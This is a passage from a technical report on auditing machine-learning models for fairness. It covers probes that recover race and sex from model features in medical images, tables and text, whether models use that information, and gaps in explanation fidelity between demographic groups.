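On two of the six models, the linear probe predicted race or sex slightly better than the more flexible MLP, perhaps because a flexible probe needs more data to train well. Overfitting usually lowers a probe's score on people it has not seen, so a high score on a clean test set is good evidence that the features contain group information, whichever probe is used.

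Some language researchers worry about the opposite problem, that a probe may be too powerful. A powerful probe meant to test whether a language model's features represent grammar might do well by memorising which words are nouns, whatever the features represent. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a control task in which each word receives a random label that it keeps wherever it occurs. Since the labels are unrelated to grammar, a probe can only learn them by memorising words. The difference between the probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task, called selectivity, is a better guide to what the features represent than accuracy alone.

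An analyst can adapt the control task by giving each patient a random label in place of their sex. If the data are split by person, a probe cannot predict the random labels of new patients, so its AUROC should be close to 0.5. A clearly higher score means information has leaked across the split, for example because some patients appear under two record numbers.

Memorising is a problem for researchers studying how a model organises information. It matters less for a bound on the fidelity gap, which depends on whether some probe can predict the group for new people. To estimate the bound, the analyst should use the strongest probe available.

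Group information may be present even when a probe scores no better than chance. The probe may have missed combinations of features, as in the blood test example, or had too little training data, or the test set may be too small to reveal a weak signal. The analyst may also have probed the wrong vector, since a neural network produces many of them. A careful report of a null result therefore includes the vector probed, the probes that failed, the amount of data they had, and the upper end of the interval for the AUROC.

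### Results for tables

Balagopalan and colleagues trained a cross-validated model to predict the protected attribute from the remaining features of each of their four datasets. Cross-validation splits the data into parts and tests the model on each part after training it on the others. The AUROC was significantly above 0.5 in all four datasets (income records, law students, intensive-care patients and defendants). It was also above 0.5 when they looked only at people with a positive outcome, or only at people with a negative one.

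The result within outcome classes matters most for the law school data, where race and passing the bar are strongly correlated. Without that result, the features might seem to predict race only because they predict who will pass.

An AUROC "significantly above 0.5" can still be close to 0.5. In a test set with 10,000 people from each group, an AUROC of 0.51 would be significant, but the bound would allow a fidelity gap of only 2 points. Balagopalan and colleagues describe their AUROCs as high, but for the law students they plot only the highest AUROC among the five racial groups, which tends to overstate how predictable a typical group is. Chance alone would put the highest of five scores a little above 0.5.

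Proxies for group membership are usually easier to identify in engineered columns than in features learned from images or text. If a probe predicts sex from a table, the analyst can look up which columns it relies on and will often find an obvious proxy such as height.

### Results for medical images

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) drew attention to the subject with *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. They trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, which radiologists generally believed to be almost impossible. On datasets from hospitals not seen in training, the networks achieved an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans, and 0.81 for mammograms.

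They then looked for a proxy that could explain this but did not find one. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, and the diagnoses alone reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65, far below the networks' scores. On X-rays labelled as showing no disease, the networks still reached an AUROC of 0.91 for Asian patients, 0.95 for Black patients and 0.94 for White patients. They could usually identify race almost as well from one ninth of the image as from all of it.

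These networks were trained specifically to predict race from the images. The results therefore show that X-rays contain information about race, but a model trained for another purpose might discard it. Probes on such a model's frozen features test whether it does.

Sourget and colleagues studied CLIP-type models, which are trained to give an X-ray and its radiology report similar vectors. A person's sex or race is not a training target. The X-rays came from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from the same Boston hospital as the intensive-care records, and the researchers kept all of each patient's images on the same side of the split. The table gives the AUROC of the linear probe and the MLP.

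| Model | Sex, linear | Sex, MLP | Race, linear | Race, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Biovil | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Biovil-t | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| CheXzero | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| CXR-CLIP | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The MLP predicted sex well and race moderately well from the features of all six models. For race, the linear probe did no better than chance on Biovil and barely better on Biovil-t. A third probe, which gives each patient the label of the most similar patients in the training data, was close to chance for race on almost every model. A study that used only this third probe would have found little sign of race in the features.

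Sourget and colleagues also tried a popular shortcut, plotting the features in two dimensions and colouring the points by group. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the features vary most. The groups were thoroughly mixed in the plots, although the probes could separate them. Group information can lie in directions that account for little of the total variation, so a plot without visible clusters is weak evidence that the features don't contain it.

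Even linear probes do well with much more data. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, used 230,697 X-rays of 60,518 patients from MIMIC-CXR. Their linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.94 for sex. The AUROC for telling Black from White patients ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 across six frozen models, with a mean of 0.83. Some of the six were trained without any medical images, including one trained only on ordinary photographs labelled by subject.

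In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), three radiologists with more than ten years of experience guessed the sex, age and race of patients from 480 chest X-rays. A linear probe on a frozen model's features predicted these attributes better than they did. A doctor therefore cannot judge by looking at the images how much group information a model has received.

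Brain scans give similar results for sex. Bajar and colleagues applied five frozen networks to two public datasets of people with and without dementia and trained a random forest on the features. The table compares its balanced accuracy for sex with the share of scans whose closest match came from the same person.

| Network | Trained on | Sex, 150 people | Sex, 69 people | Same person, 150 people | Same person, 69 people |
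|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnatCL | Brain scans | 68% | 69% | 92% | 99% |
| 3D-Neuro-SimCLR | Brain scans | 70% | 78% | 66% | 97% |
| Brain-MRI-SSL | Brain scans | 91% | 95% | 58% | 97% |
| DINO-ViT | Ordinary photographs | 79% | 87% | 82% | 97% |
| SAM-Med3D | Scans of many organs | 86% | 89% | 14% | 78% |

AnatCL's features were the best for recognising individuals and the worst for predicting sex. Testing for one kind of personal information is therefore a poor substitute for testing for another. With 69 people, chance could move a balanced accuracy of 70% by about ten points in either direction, so the smaller differences between networks may not be real.

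Race is harder to predict from some scans than from chest X-rays. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), researchers trained networks to predict age, sex and race from ultrasound videos of the heart. The networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate and generalized poorly to other institutions. The researchers concluded that the networks predicted race indirectly, through other patient characteristics that differed between racial groups in the data. A probe would also detect this indirect information, but its AUROC at one hospital may be a poor guide to its AUROC at another.

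### Results for text

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), Elazar and Goldberg studied neural networks trained to classify texts for tasks other than predicting demographics. A classifier trained on the networks' internal features could still recover demographic information about the writers.

Large language models raise the same issue, because companies often store the models' vectors for search or monitoring. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) withheld the field for race from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they used to summarise hospital stays. They then tested whether a probe could recover race from vectors that the model computes while reading a patient's notes. The probes classified cases into five racial groups, equally represented in both the 20,000 training cases and the 2,500 test cases, so guessing gives an accuracy of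 0.20.

Accuracy was about 0.23 using the vector at the last token of the input (a token is a word or part of a word) and about 0.32 using the average of the vectors at all the tokens. Averaging may help because it collects clues to race that are scattered through the notes. An auditor who tested only the last vector would have found a weak signal and missed the stronger one in the average.

Liu and colleagues also told the model to be neutral about demographics. The accuracy for the last vector was then 0.234 (95% interval 0.218 to 0.251), so the instruction did not remove the information. Part of the signal comes from the way doctors write. A classifier given only doctors' summaries identified the recorded race with an accuracy of about 0.30.

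These accuracies can't be compared directly with the AUROCs for X-rays, which are higher but on a different scale. An accuracy of 0.32 among five groups means that the probe is right about one time in three, while random guessing would be right one time in five. Converting this accuracy into an AUROC for two groups would require the underlying scores.

### Does the model use the information?

A probe shows that group information is present in the features, but not that the model uses it for its predictions. Early studies were quick to infer use from presence. Elazar and Goldberg took their result to imply that the classifiers' decisions probably depend on demographic attributes. Gichoya and colleagues also predicted race from the features of models trained to detect disease, and warned that such models might rely on it.

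Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, argued that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient to conclude that a model uses race. The last layer of a neural network makes the prediction by adding up the features with certain weights. A probe replaces that layer with a new one and learns new weights. Its success shows that some set of weights can predict race from the features, but the model's own weights may not use that information.

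Suppose a hospital has four equally common kinds of patient, and each patient has two test results.

| Patient | First test | Second test | Sum | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 3 | 1 | 4 | Low risk |
| Woman | 5 | 3 | 8 | High risk |
| Man | 1 | 3 | 4 | Low risk |
| Man | 3 | 5 | 8 | High risk |

The black box adds the two results and flags patients whose sum is above 6. A probe can predict sex perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, by subtracting the second result from the first. But the sum is unrelated to sex, so the black box makes no use of this information and flags half of the women and half of the men.

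Glocker and colleagues then examined whether unequal performance in real models requires the use of race. They trained networks on two large X-ray datasets, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, to detect several conditions and to recognise images with no finding. They chose a cut-off at which the network wrongly declared 20% of patients with a finding to have none. For Black patients, the rate was 23% in CheXpert and 25% in MIMIC-CXR. When they resampled the test sets so that the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease prevalence, the rates for Black patients fell to 20% and 21%.

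Most of this disparity therefore came from the make-up of the test sets. The same correction had much less effect on the results for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The false alarm rate for Black patients rose only from 16% to 18% in CheXpert and from 15% to 16% in MIMIC-CXR, still below the 20% target. The remaining difference could come from the model using race, or from differences in the disease or the labels that the resampling did not correct.

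Researchers on the other side of the debate see a closer link between the presence of group information in features and unfairness. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), they trained networks to detect disease in X-rays and in images of the eye and skin. Probes on the frozen features predicted age, sex, race and the combination of sex and race. The paper presents these results under the heading "Algorithmic encoding of attributes leads to fairness gaps". The probes alone show only that the features encode these attributes, not that the encoding leads to fairness gaps, since the last layer can ignore an encoded attribute, as in the example of the two tests.

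### Tests that separate presence from use

Comparing models is one way to test whether they use the group information they encode. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) proposes checking whether how strongly a model encodes a protected attribute correlates with how fair its predictions are. If models that encode more information about age are also less fair to older patients, they may be using age as a shortcut. If fairness does not change with the encoding, the unfairness probably has another source. The test is most convincing when the models differ in little else, because across models trained on different data, a third factor such as the mix of patients could affect both measures.

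Glocker and colleagues proposed comparing directions in the features instead. They train one network to predict disease, sex and race from shared features and check whether the groups separate along the same directions as disease. In the example of the two tests, they would not, because risk rises with the sum and sex depends on the difference, and these directions are at right angles. If the directions do align, a prediction of disease is also partly a prediction of the group, and the alignment alone doesn't show whether the cause is a shortcut or a real difference between groups in how common the disease is.

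A third approach is to remove the information and see what changes. Kim and colleagues did this for 24 patient characteristics, ten findings on chest X-rays and six frozen models. For each characteristic, they estimated the part of the features that a linear model could predict from it and subtracted that part. They then trained a new classifier for each finding and measured how far its AUROC fell, a drop they call the dependence on the characteristic.

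| Characteristic | AUROC of the probe | Average drop in AUROC for findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

The easiest attribute to predict mattered least, and heart failure mattered at least ten times as much as race or sex. The strength of a characteristic's association with the finding in the patient records best accounted for the size of the drop, explaining about half of the variation. Heart failure often comes with an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs, so a classifier that detects these signs also picks up heart failure. Sex has a weaker association with the ten findings. Age was both easy to predict and useful, with a drop of 0.012.

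This is strong evidence that a model can make little use of a characteristic even when a probe predicts it with a high AUROC. However, the test removes only what a linear method can find, and an MLP could still predict sex and race well afterwards. When the team used a non-linear removal method, sex and race again had the smallest effects of the five characteristics tested.

The second limit is that Kim and colleagues trained a new classifier after the removal. If the original classifier had relied on race, the new one might have used other features that worked equally well, and the AUROC would hardly have changed. The test therefore measures whether a classifier needs the information more than whether a given classifier uses it. To test whether it does, one could keep the trained classifier fixed, change only the group information in its input, and see which patients' predictions change.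 Individual predictions, which local explanations aim to explain, can also change while the AUROC stays stable.

Third, the models were frozen, and only the last layer was trained to detect the findings. A network trained from start to finish on a hospital's own data has more opportunity to learn a shortcut. The networks in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* were trained for disease from the start, so both sets of results may be correct for the kind of model each study used.

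Kim and colleagues also found that unequal performance need not come from the use of race. For each finding, they compared the racial groups with the highest and lowest AUROC. The difference averaged 0.071, dozens of times the drop in AUROC from removing race, and removing race only narrowed it to 0.070. Removing heart failure and an irregular heart rhythm, which are correlated with race, widened it to 0.079. Some of the difference is probably noise, since the lowest score among four groups is often that of a small group. Averaged over all findings, the groups' AUROCs were much closer, between 0.752 and 0.767.

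### Presence, use and the fidelity of explanations

Group information can harm explanations even when the black box does not use it, as the four patients with two tests show. Suppose the hospital wants a simpler explanation that uses only the first test, such as "patients are at high risk if their first result is above 2." For the men, whose first results are 1 and 3, this rule matches the black box both times. Both women have first results above 2, so the rule classifies both as high risk, but the black box disagrees about one of them. Fidelity is therefore 100% for men and 50% for women.

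A cut-off of 4 reverses the gap, because the explanation is right about both women but misses the man at high risk. Any other cut-off that changes a label is worse overall and gives a fidelity of 50% for each sex. The hospital can only choose which sex gets the poorer explanation, or give both a poor one, even though the black box does not use sex and treats men and women alike.

The gap arises because the explanation drops a feature, which is common because explanations usually keep only a few features to stay readable. The difference between the sexes cancels out when the two test results are added, but it remains in the first result alone. Kim and colleagues' test would find no dependence on sex here. Subtracting each sex's average from the results of both tests turns the four patients into two pairs, each a woman and a man with identical results, and the sum still separates high risk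 from low. The first adjusted result alone would then explain the black box perfectly for everyone. Removing group information from the features can thus improve an explanation even when the black box never used that information.

A black box's use of a proxy for group membership does not by itself make explanations unequal, because an explanation that treats the proxy exactly as the black box does has no fidelity gap.

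An explanation can pick up group information that the black box ignores, so the bound on the fidelity gap depends on whether the features contain that information, not on whether the black box uses it. The actual gap depends on where a particular black box and its explanation disagree. When the AUROC is as high as it is for sex in chest X-rays, the bound rules out almost nothing. A probe AUROC of 0.97 allows a gap of up to 94 points, so an auditor has to measure the actual gap directly.

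## Audits of explanation quality by group

Auditors measure gaps in explanation quality by scoring the explanation of each test case and comparing the groups' average scores.

Balagopalan and colleagues ran this audit on the four datasets, two black boxes and four explanation methods introduced earlier. They measured fidelity on the 10% of records kept for testing, ran each experiment five times, and used a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether a gap was greater than zero. With five runs, the p-value falls below 0.05 only if the gap is positive in all five.

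Passing this test is weak evidence about people outside the test set. On the recidivism data, the five runs seem to have shared one test set of 615 defendants and differed only in the random steps of training and explanation. The accuracy of the logistic regression had a standard deviation of 0.0 points across the runs, but it would have been about two points if each run had used different defendants. With a fidelity of 95%, chance could easily produce a two-point gap between the racial groups in a test set of that size. The Adult test set has almost 4,900 people, so a 20-point gap there is too large to be chance.

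### Fidelity gaps on tabular data

The table gives the mean gap in accuracy between groups, in percentage points, for three of the four methods. SHAP had no gap when it kept all the features.

| Dataset | Black box | LIME | GAM | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Logistic regression | 2.4 | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| Adult | Neural network | 20.6 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| LSAC | Logistic regression | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
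| LSAC | Neural network | 12.2 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| MIMIC | Logistic regression | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| MIMIC | Neural network | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Recidivism | Logistic regression | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Recidivism | Neural network | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

Twenty of the 24 gaps are below five points, and the other four come from neural networks on Adult or LSAC. The GAM has a gap of less than one point for every logistic regression. A GAM can reproduce a logistic regression almost exactly, because its curves can be straight lines.

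The size of a gap depends heavily on the metric. On Adult, LIME's accuracy differs by 20.6 points between the sexes, but its AUROC differs by only 3.0 points and its mean error by 0.8. LIME therefore ranked people of both sexes much as the neural network did, but put many more people of one sex on the wrong side of the 0.5 cut-off. This is probably because the network predicts a high income more often for men, so more of their predictions lie near the cut-off, where a small error changes the label.

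The opposite happened on MIMIC, where the decision tree's gap for the logistic regression was 1.2 points in accuracy but 8.1 points in AUROC. The logistic regression predicted death for only about 4% of patients, roughly 85 people in the test set, so the AUROC gap depends on how the tree ranked those patients.

The LSAC results also depend on whether the black box's training data was balanced between passes and failures. Without balancing, LIME's accuracy gap for the neural network fell from 12.2 to 2.9 points. The network then predicts that almost everyone will pass, so an explanation that nearly always predicts a pass will agree with it for every racial group. The decision tree's AUROC gap, however, rose from 5.8 to 21.7 points.

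The introduction to this audit reports gaps of up to 7% between groups and fidelity up to 21% below average for disadvantaged groups, without naming the metrics. The 21% matches the maximum accuracy gap from the average, 21.4 points, for LIME and the neural network on LSAC. The 7% is probably the mean AUROC gap between groups in the same experiment, which was 6.6 points. If so, the two figures use different measures of agreement as well as different definitions of the gap. Some gaps between groups were also larger than 7%. Even in the main experiments, with the balanced LSAC data, they reached 8.1 points in AUROC and 20.6 points in accuracy.

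### Shorter explanations

A full SHAP explanation matches the black box exactly, so it cannot have a gap. If $\phi_i$ is the share of feature $i$, an explanation that keeps only a set $S$ of features has an error equal to the sum of the shares it drops:

$$B(x) - E_S(x) = \sum_{i \notin S} \phi_i$$

Suppose the average predicted risk of death is 13%, and the black box predicts a risk of 60% for both a man and a woman. For the man, three features add 30, 16 and 1 percentage points to the average. For the woman, two features add 20 and 12 points, and five others add 3 points each. An explanation that keeps only the two largest contributions gives 59% for the man and 45% for the woman. With a cut-off of 50%, this matches the black box's label for the man but not for the woman. If women's risk more often comes from many small contributions, short explanations will be less accurate for women.

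Balagopalan and colleagues found that both SHAP and LIME had larger gaps on MIMIC when they used fewer features to explain the neural network. Results on Adult were similar. The pattern was less regular for the global methods, although decision trees with few features sometimes had larger gaps. A SHAP explanation for a MIMIC patient has no gap only if it lists all 49 features, which is too many for most doctors to read. The gaps in the table, which come from explanations that could use all the features, may therefore be smaller than the gaps doctors would see in practice.

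A small fidelity gap can also result from LIME's settings. The team varied how far LIME's synthetic points fell from the case, and gaps were small when the points were either very close or very far away. Distant points get almost no weight, so LIME matched the prediction at the case itself nearly 100% of the time. Such an explanation has no fidelity gap by this measure, but it may be a poor guide to how the prediction would change if the patient's features changed a little.

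### Which group gets the poorer explanation

Balagopalan and colleagues' table for the global methods gives little support to their claim that the worst-served groups are generally minoritized ones. The claim is plausible, because a model fitted to everyone mostly fits the largest group. But the group with the lowest fidelity was the largest group in seven of 16 cases, the smallest in six, and one in between in three. In the three datasets with only two groups, the larger and the smaller group each had the lowest fidelity six times.

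The largest gap in the audit probably disadvantaged men. For LIME and the neural network on Adult, accuracy for the worse-served group was 6.9 points below the average and 20.6 points below the other group. With two groups, the first gap divided by the second equals the better-served group's share of the test set, here about a third. Women make up about a third of Adult, which suggests they were the better-served group.

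On MIMIC, by contrast, explanation fidelity was lowest for women in all four cases. An auditor therefore has to measure fidelity for every group, not just the one that seems most at risk.

### Balanced and robust training

Because explanation models may fit some groups poorly, the team tried training decision trees on balanced data, repeating the records of smaller groups until all groups were the same size. This did not reliably reduce the gaps between groups. On MIMIC, the AUROC gap shrank for the neural network but grew substantially for the logistic regression.

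LIME needs another approach because its synthetic points have no sex or race. The team used Just Train Twice, which fits a first model, finds the points it mislabels, and gives them more weight when fitting a second model. AUROC gaps for neural networks shrank on three datasets but not on the recidivism data. The improvement on Adult was significant only at the lenient 0.1 level, and gaps of one to two points remained. Overall fidelity hardly changed with either method.

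Balancing the groups in the black box's own training data also had mixed effects. On LSAC, LIME's maximum accuracy gap from the average fell from 21.4 to 12.6 points for the neural network but rose from 11.5 to 17.4 points for the decision tree.

Giving a group extra weight can help when an explanation model has seen too few people from that group. It helps less when the model is too simple to match the black box for everyone. In the earlier example of an explanation based on one of two blood tests, changing the cut-off only changed which sex got the poorer explanation.

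### Stability, consistency and sparsity

An explanation can match a prediction and still be of little use, for example if it changes completely when a patient's blood pressure changes by one point. In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) compared groups on several properties of their explanations, including this kind of stability. They used the German Credit and Student Performance datasets, with sex as the protected attribute, and the COMPAS recidivism dataset, with race as the protected attribute.

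They applied six explanation methods to a logistic regression and a neural network. Three (LIME, SHAP and MAPLE) fit simple models around the case being explained. The other three (vanilla gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients) use the network's gradients, which measure how fast its output changes as each feature changes.

| Measure | How it works | Significant group differences |
|---|---|---|
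| Ground-truth fidelity | Share of the explanation's top five features that are also the logistic regression's top five | 2 of 18 |
| Prediction gap | Change in the prediction after adding noise to every feature outside the explanation's top five | 11 of 36 |
| Instability | Change in the explanation after adding noise to all features | 5 of 36 |
| Inconsistency | Change in the explanation when the method runs again on the same case | 1 of 36 |
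| Sparsity | Number of features with an importance above 0.01 | 11 of 36 |

Dai and colleagues use the term "fidelity" for the first two measures, which test whether an explanation identifies the features the model uses. This report uses the term "faithfulness" for that property. A large prediction gap means the explanation missed features that mattered.

Of 162 comparisons, 30 (18.5%) showed a significant difference. Chance alone would produce about eight at the 0.05 level, so some of the differences are real. Of the 20 combinations of method, model and dataset with any difference, half differed on only one measure. An auditor who tests just one property can therefore miss a difference in another.

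The paper concludes that differences are more likely when the black box is complex. Its counts support this for the prediction gap, where seven of the 11 differences involved neural networks. But across all four measures that apply to both kinds of model, the neural networks had 15 differences in 72 comparisons and the logistic regressions had nearly as many, with 13.

Explanations can differ in sparsity between groups without being faulty. If a lender's model uses three features for most men and eight for most women, accurate explanations will be longer for women. Cutting the women's explanations to three features would make them less faithful. Dai and colleagues therefore treat differences in fidelity and consistency as problems with the explanation method, but note that differences in stability and sparsity may come from the model being explained.

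### Audits of language models

Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues carried out a much larger audit on text in *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025). They fine-tuned five small language models (TinyBERT, BERT, FairBERTa, GPT-2 and RoBERTa-large) to classify short texts. They then scored how much each word contributed to the prediction with six attribution methods: LIME, SHAP and four based on gradients.

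Seven metrics measured the quality of the explanations. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted probability after deleting the words with the highest importance scores, and sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those words. "Soft" versions of these two metrics mask part of each word's vector instead of deleting whole words, because a sentence with missing words may be unlike the model's training data. Sparsity and the Gini index measure how concentrated the scores are, and sensitivity measures how much they change when the input changes slightly.

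The texts came from three sources. GECO contains pairs of sentences that differ only in gendered words such as "he" and "she", and the task is to classify the gender of either the whole sentence or its subject. Stereotypes, which the team generated with a language model, contains the same kind of pairs, but the task is to recognise whether a sentence expresses a common stereotype. COMPAS contains defendants' records written out as text, and the task is to predict re-offending.

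Of 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, metric and run, 3,647 (72.4%) showed a significant difference in scores between male and female texts. In 2,761 (54.8%), the difference was at least 0.2 standard deviations. Statisticians usually consider a difference of 0.2 small. If scores are normally distributed, a random text from the higher-scoring group then scores higher than one from the other group about 56% of the time.

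The six methods had differences of at least this size in 49% to 60% of their combinations. Integrated Gradients had the lowest rate, and a variant that multiplies its scores by the input had the highest. In the audit by Dai and colleagues, however, Integrated Gradients had the most frequent differences, so neither audit is a good basis for choosing a method for other data.

Dhaini and colleagues also suggest that larger models may be less prone to these differences, partly because RoBERTa-large, the largest of the five models, showed few of them on COMPAS. But its true positive rate on COMPAS was 0% and its true negative rate was 100%, so it apparently gave every defendant the same label. Finding few differences in the explanations of a model that always gives the same label is not evidence that larger models are less prone to them.

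### Audits of image models

Doctors are often shown explanations of image models as heatmaps over the parts of a picture that mattered most. *Are Explanations Faithful Across Skin Tones?* (2026) compares the faithfulness of such heatmaps between skin tones for two models that classify skin conditions, DINOv3 and PanDerm. It uses two metrics, deletion and insertion. Deletion removes the highlighted pixels in order of importance and tracks how quickly the model's score falls. Insertion starts without the image, adds the same pixels in the same order, and tracks how quickly the score rises.

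The quality of DINOv3's explanations differed significantly between skin tones, but the skin tones with better explanations on the deletion metric had worse ones on the insertion metric. PanDerm had no significant gap in explanation quality, and its accuracy also differed less between skin tones.

Such a reversal can happen when the evidence is more redundant in one group. Suppose that group's images usually show two similar patches of diseased skin, and the heatmap highlights only one. Adding the highlighted patch is enough for a confident prediction, so insertion gives a good score. Deleting it leaves the other patch, so the prediction hardly changes and deletion gives a poor score. In a group whose images show only one patch, the heatmap would do well on both metrics, but inserting a faint patch might raise the model's confidence more slowly. Neither metric is wrong, but an auditor who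 used only one would be misled about which group had the better explanations.

*Beyond Predictive Fairness* (2026) compares explanation heatmaps across ethnic groups for a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs. The heatmaps were similar across groups and differed less than the model's predictive performance did. However, the comparison covers only correctly classified cases, and similar heatmaps may be equally unfaithful to the model for every group.

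### Do gaps grow with group information?

The clearest evidence in these audits is a comparison of two black boxes on the Adult dataset, where LIME's accuracy gap was 2.4 points for the logistic regression and 20.6 points for the neural network. Both models received the same features about the same people, so both had the same group information. The difference must come from how well LIME could imitate each model.

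The recidivism data show that features can contain a good deal of group information without producing large fidelity gaps. The black boxes' average predictions differed by about 22 points between the two racial groups, so by the earlier bound, the best possible probe for race must have an AUROC of at least about 0.61. Yet no fidelity gap exceeded 2.4 points.

Dhaini and colleagues expected to find differences most often on GECO, where gender is the label itself, less often on Stereotypes, and least often on COMPAS, and they report that the results confirm this. Adding up the runs in their tables gives the following shares of significant differences.

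| Metrics | GECO | Stereotypes | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Soft versions | 98% | 17% | 40% |
| Gini index | 70% | 68% | 65% |
| Sparsity | 49% | 40% | 57% |
| Sensitivity | 91% | 53% | 55% |
| All seven metrics | 83% | 48% | 55% |

GECO clearly ranks first, but the order of COMPAS and Stereotypes is uncertain. COMPAS had more significant differences, though it also has almost twice as many texts, which makes small differences easier to detect.

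This ranking reflects how much gender matters for the task, not how well the text predicts gender. The sentences in Stereotypes state the gender as plainly as those in GECO do, and the COMPAS texts include the word "male" or "female". A probe could predict gender almost perfectly from all three. Since the texts contain about the same amount of information about gender, the fall from 83% to about 50% probably has more to do with how the models used that information than with how much was available.

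The team then tested whether biased pre-training caused the gaps. They started BERT and GPT-2 from random weights and trained them only on GECO, which they call unbiased because the two sentences in each pair become identical once the gendered words are masked. More than 80% of the comparisons still showed a significant difference, so earlier training on biased text cannot be the only cause. But the models saw the gendered words and had to use them to do the task, so the experiment does not show that gaps can arise without group information.

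It also doesn't show that the explanation methods are partly at fault, as the paper suggests. Suppose a classifier labels a sentence female if it contains a word such as "she", and male otherwise. Deleting "she" changes the label, so a good explanation of a female sentence scores well on comprehensiveness. No deletion changes the label of a male sentence, so even a perfect explanation scores close to zero. This difference comes entirely from the classifier. Dhaini and colleagues found evidence of this kind of effect, since the faithfulness scores for a given model were often better for the same gender whichever explanation method they used.

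Audits of written explanations face the same difficulty. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how five language models justify decisions about different groups, using 400 pairs of prompts in four regulated fields. The models' explanations differed systematically by group, but different groups were disadvantaged in different ways. The paper's automated metrics, such as how often an explanation hedges, can detect these differences without access to a model's internals, but without that access they cannot trace the differences to an internal cause.

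Van den Bulck and colleagues sorted the differences they found by mechanism, but they could not classify every case. The admission test score appeared in one model's explanations of law school decisions for 67% of non-white students and 11% of white students, and the cause remained unclear.

An audit of finished models compares groups that differ in many ways, including size, how common the outcome is, and how close their predictions lie to the cut-off. Any of these differences can produce a gap in explanation quality. To isolate the effect of group information, researchers have to change the group information in the features, retrain the models, and measure the gap again.

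## The experiment that removed group-predictive features

Balagopalan and colleagues discarded every feature that seemed to reveal a person's sex or race from the intensive-care records (MIMIC) and the law school records (LSAC). They then retrained the black boxes and the explanation models on the remaining features and measured the fidelity gaps again. The gaps in accuracy almost disappeared, and the team concluded that fidelity gaps decrease when the features contain less group information. That may well be true, but the experiment also changed other things that could have narrowed the gaps.

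### Results for intensive-care patients

The team used mutual information to measure how much each feature reveals about the protected attribute, and kept only the features that scored zero. On MIMIC, this left 10 of the 49 features. A probe trained on all ten together predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.54, and with an AUROC below 0.57 both among patients who died and among those who survived.

The team then trained a new logistic regression and a new neural network on the ten features, and fitted a new GAM and a new decision tree to each. The new black boxes still predicted death with an AUROC above 0.7, compared with 0.81 for the original logistic regression and 0.78 for the original network. The table gives the gaps between the sexes in percentage points.

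| Black box | Explanation | Accuracy gap before | Accuracy gap after | AUROC gap before | AUROC gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | GAM | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Logistic regression | Decision tree | 1.2 | 0.1 | 8.1 | 6.6 |
| Neural network | GAM | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Neural network | Decision tree | 2.0 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 6.1 |

All four accuracy gaps fell, and those that remained for the logistic regression were not significantly greater than zero. The AUROC gaps did not fall consistently. The AUROC gap doubled for the tree that explains the neural network, although this figure varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points.

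In theory, a best possible AUROC of 0.54 allows accuracy gaps of up to 8 points. Even the original gaps were far smaller than that, so they did not have to fall to be consistent with the theory.

MIMIC also left little room for improvement because its accuracy gaps were already small. LIME's 20.6-point gap on the Adult data would have been a better test, but the paper reports the feature-removal experiment only for MIMIC and LSAC, and only for the two global methods.

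### Results for law students

On LSAC, removing the features that predict race also removes most of the information that predicts passing the bar, and every retrained model predicted that everyone would pass. The fidelity gap is then zero, but it would be zero for any constant black box, however well the features predicted race. Balagopalan and colleagues call these explanations trivial.

They repeated the experiment after balancing passes and failures in the black box's training data. The decision tree then matched the neural network perfectly, with no gap in accuracy or AUROC. The GAM had gaps of 0.8 points in accuracy and 0.6 in AUROC. With all the features and the same kind of balancing, the accuracy gaps had been 7.4 points for the tree and 7.3 for the GAM.

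However, the new network predicted who would pass with an AUROC of only 0.62, compared with 0.83 for the original, so its advantage over guessing was almost two thirds smaller. It also seems to be very simple, since a shallow tree could copy it exactly. The law school result is therefore at least as much evidence that simple black boxes are easy to explain as it is about group information.

### What mutual information measures

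The mutual information between a feature $X$ and a protected attribute $A$ compares how often each pair of values occurs with how often it would occur if the two were unrelated:

$$I(X;A) = \sum_{x,a} p(x,a) \log_2 \frac{p(x,a)}{p(x)\,p(a)}$$

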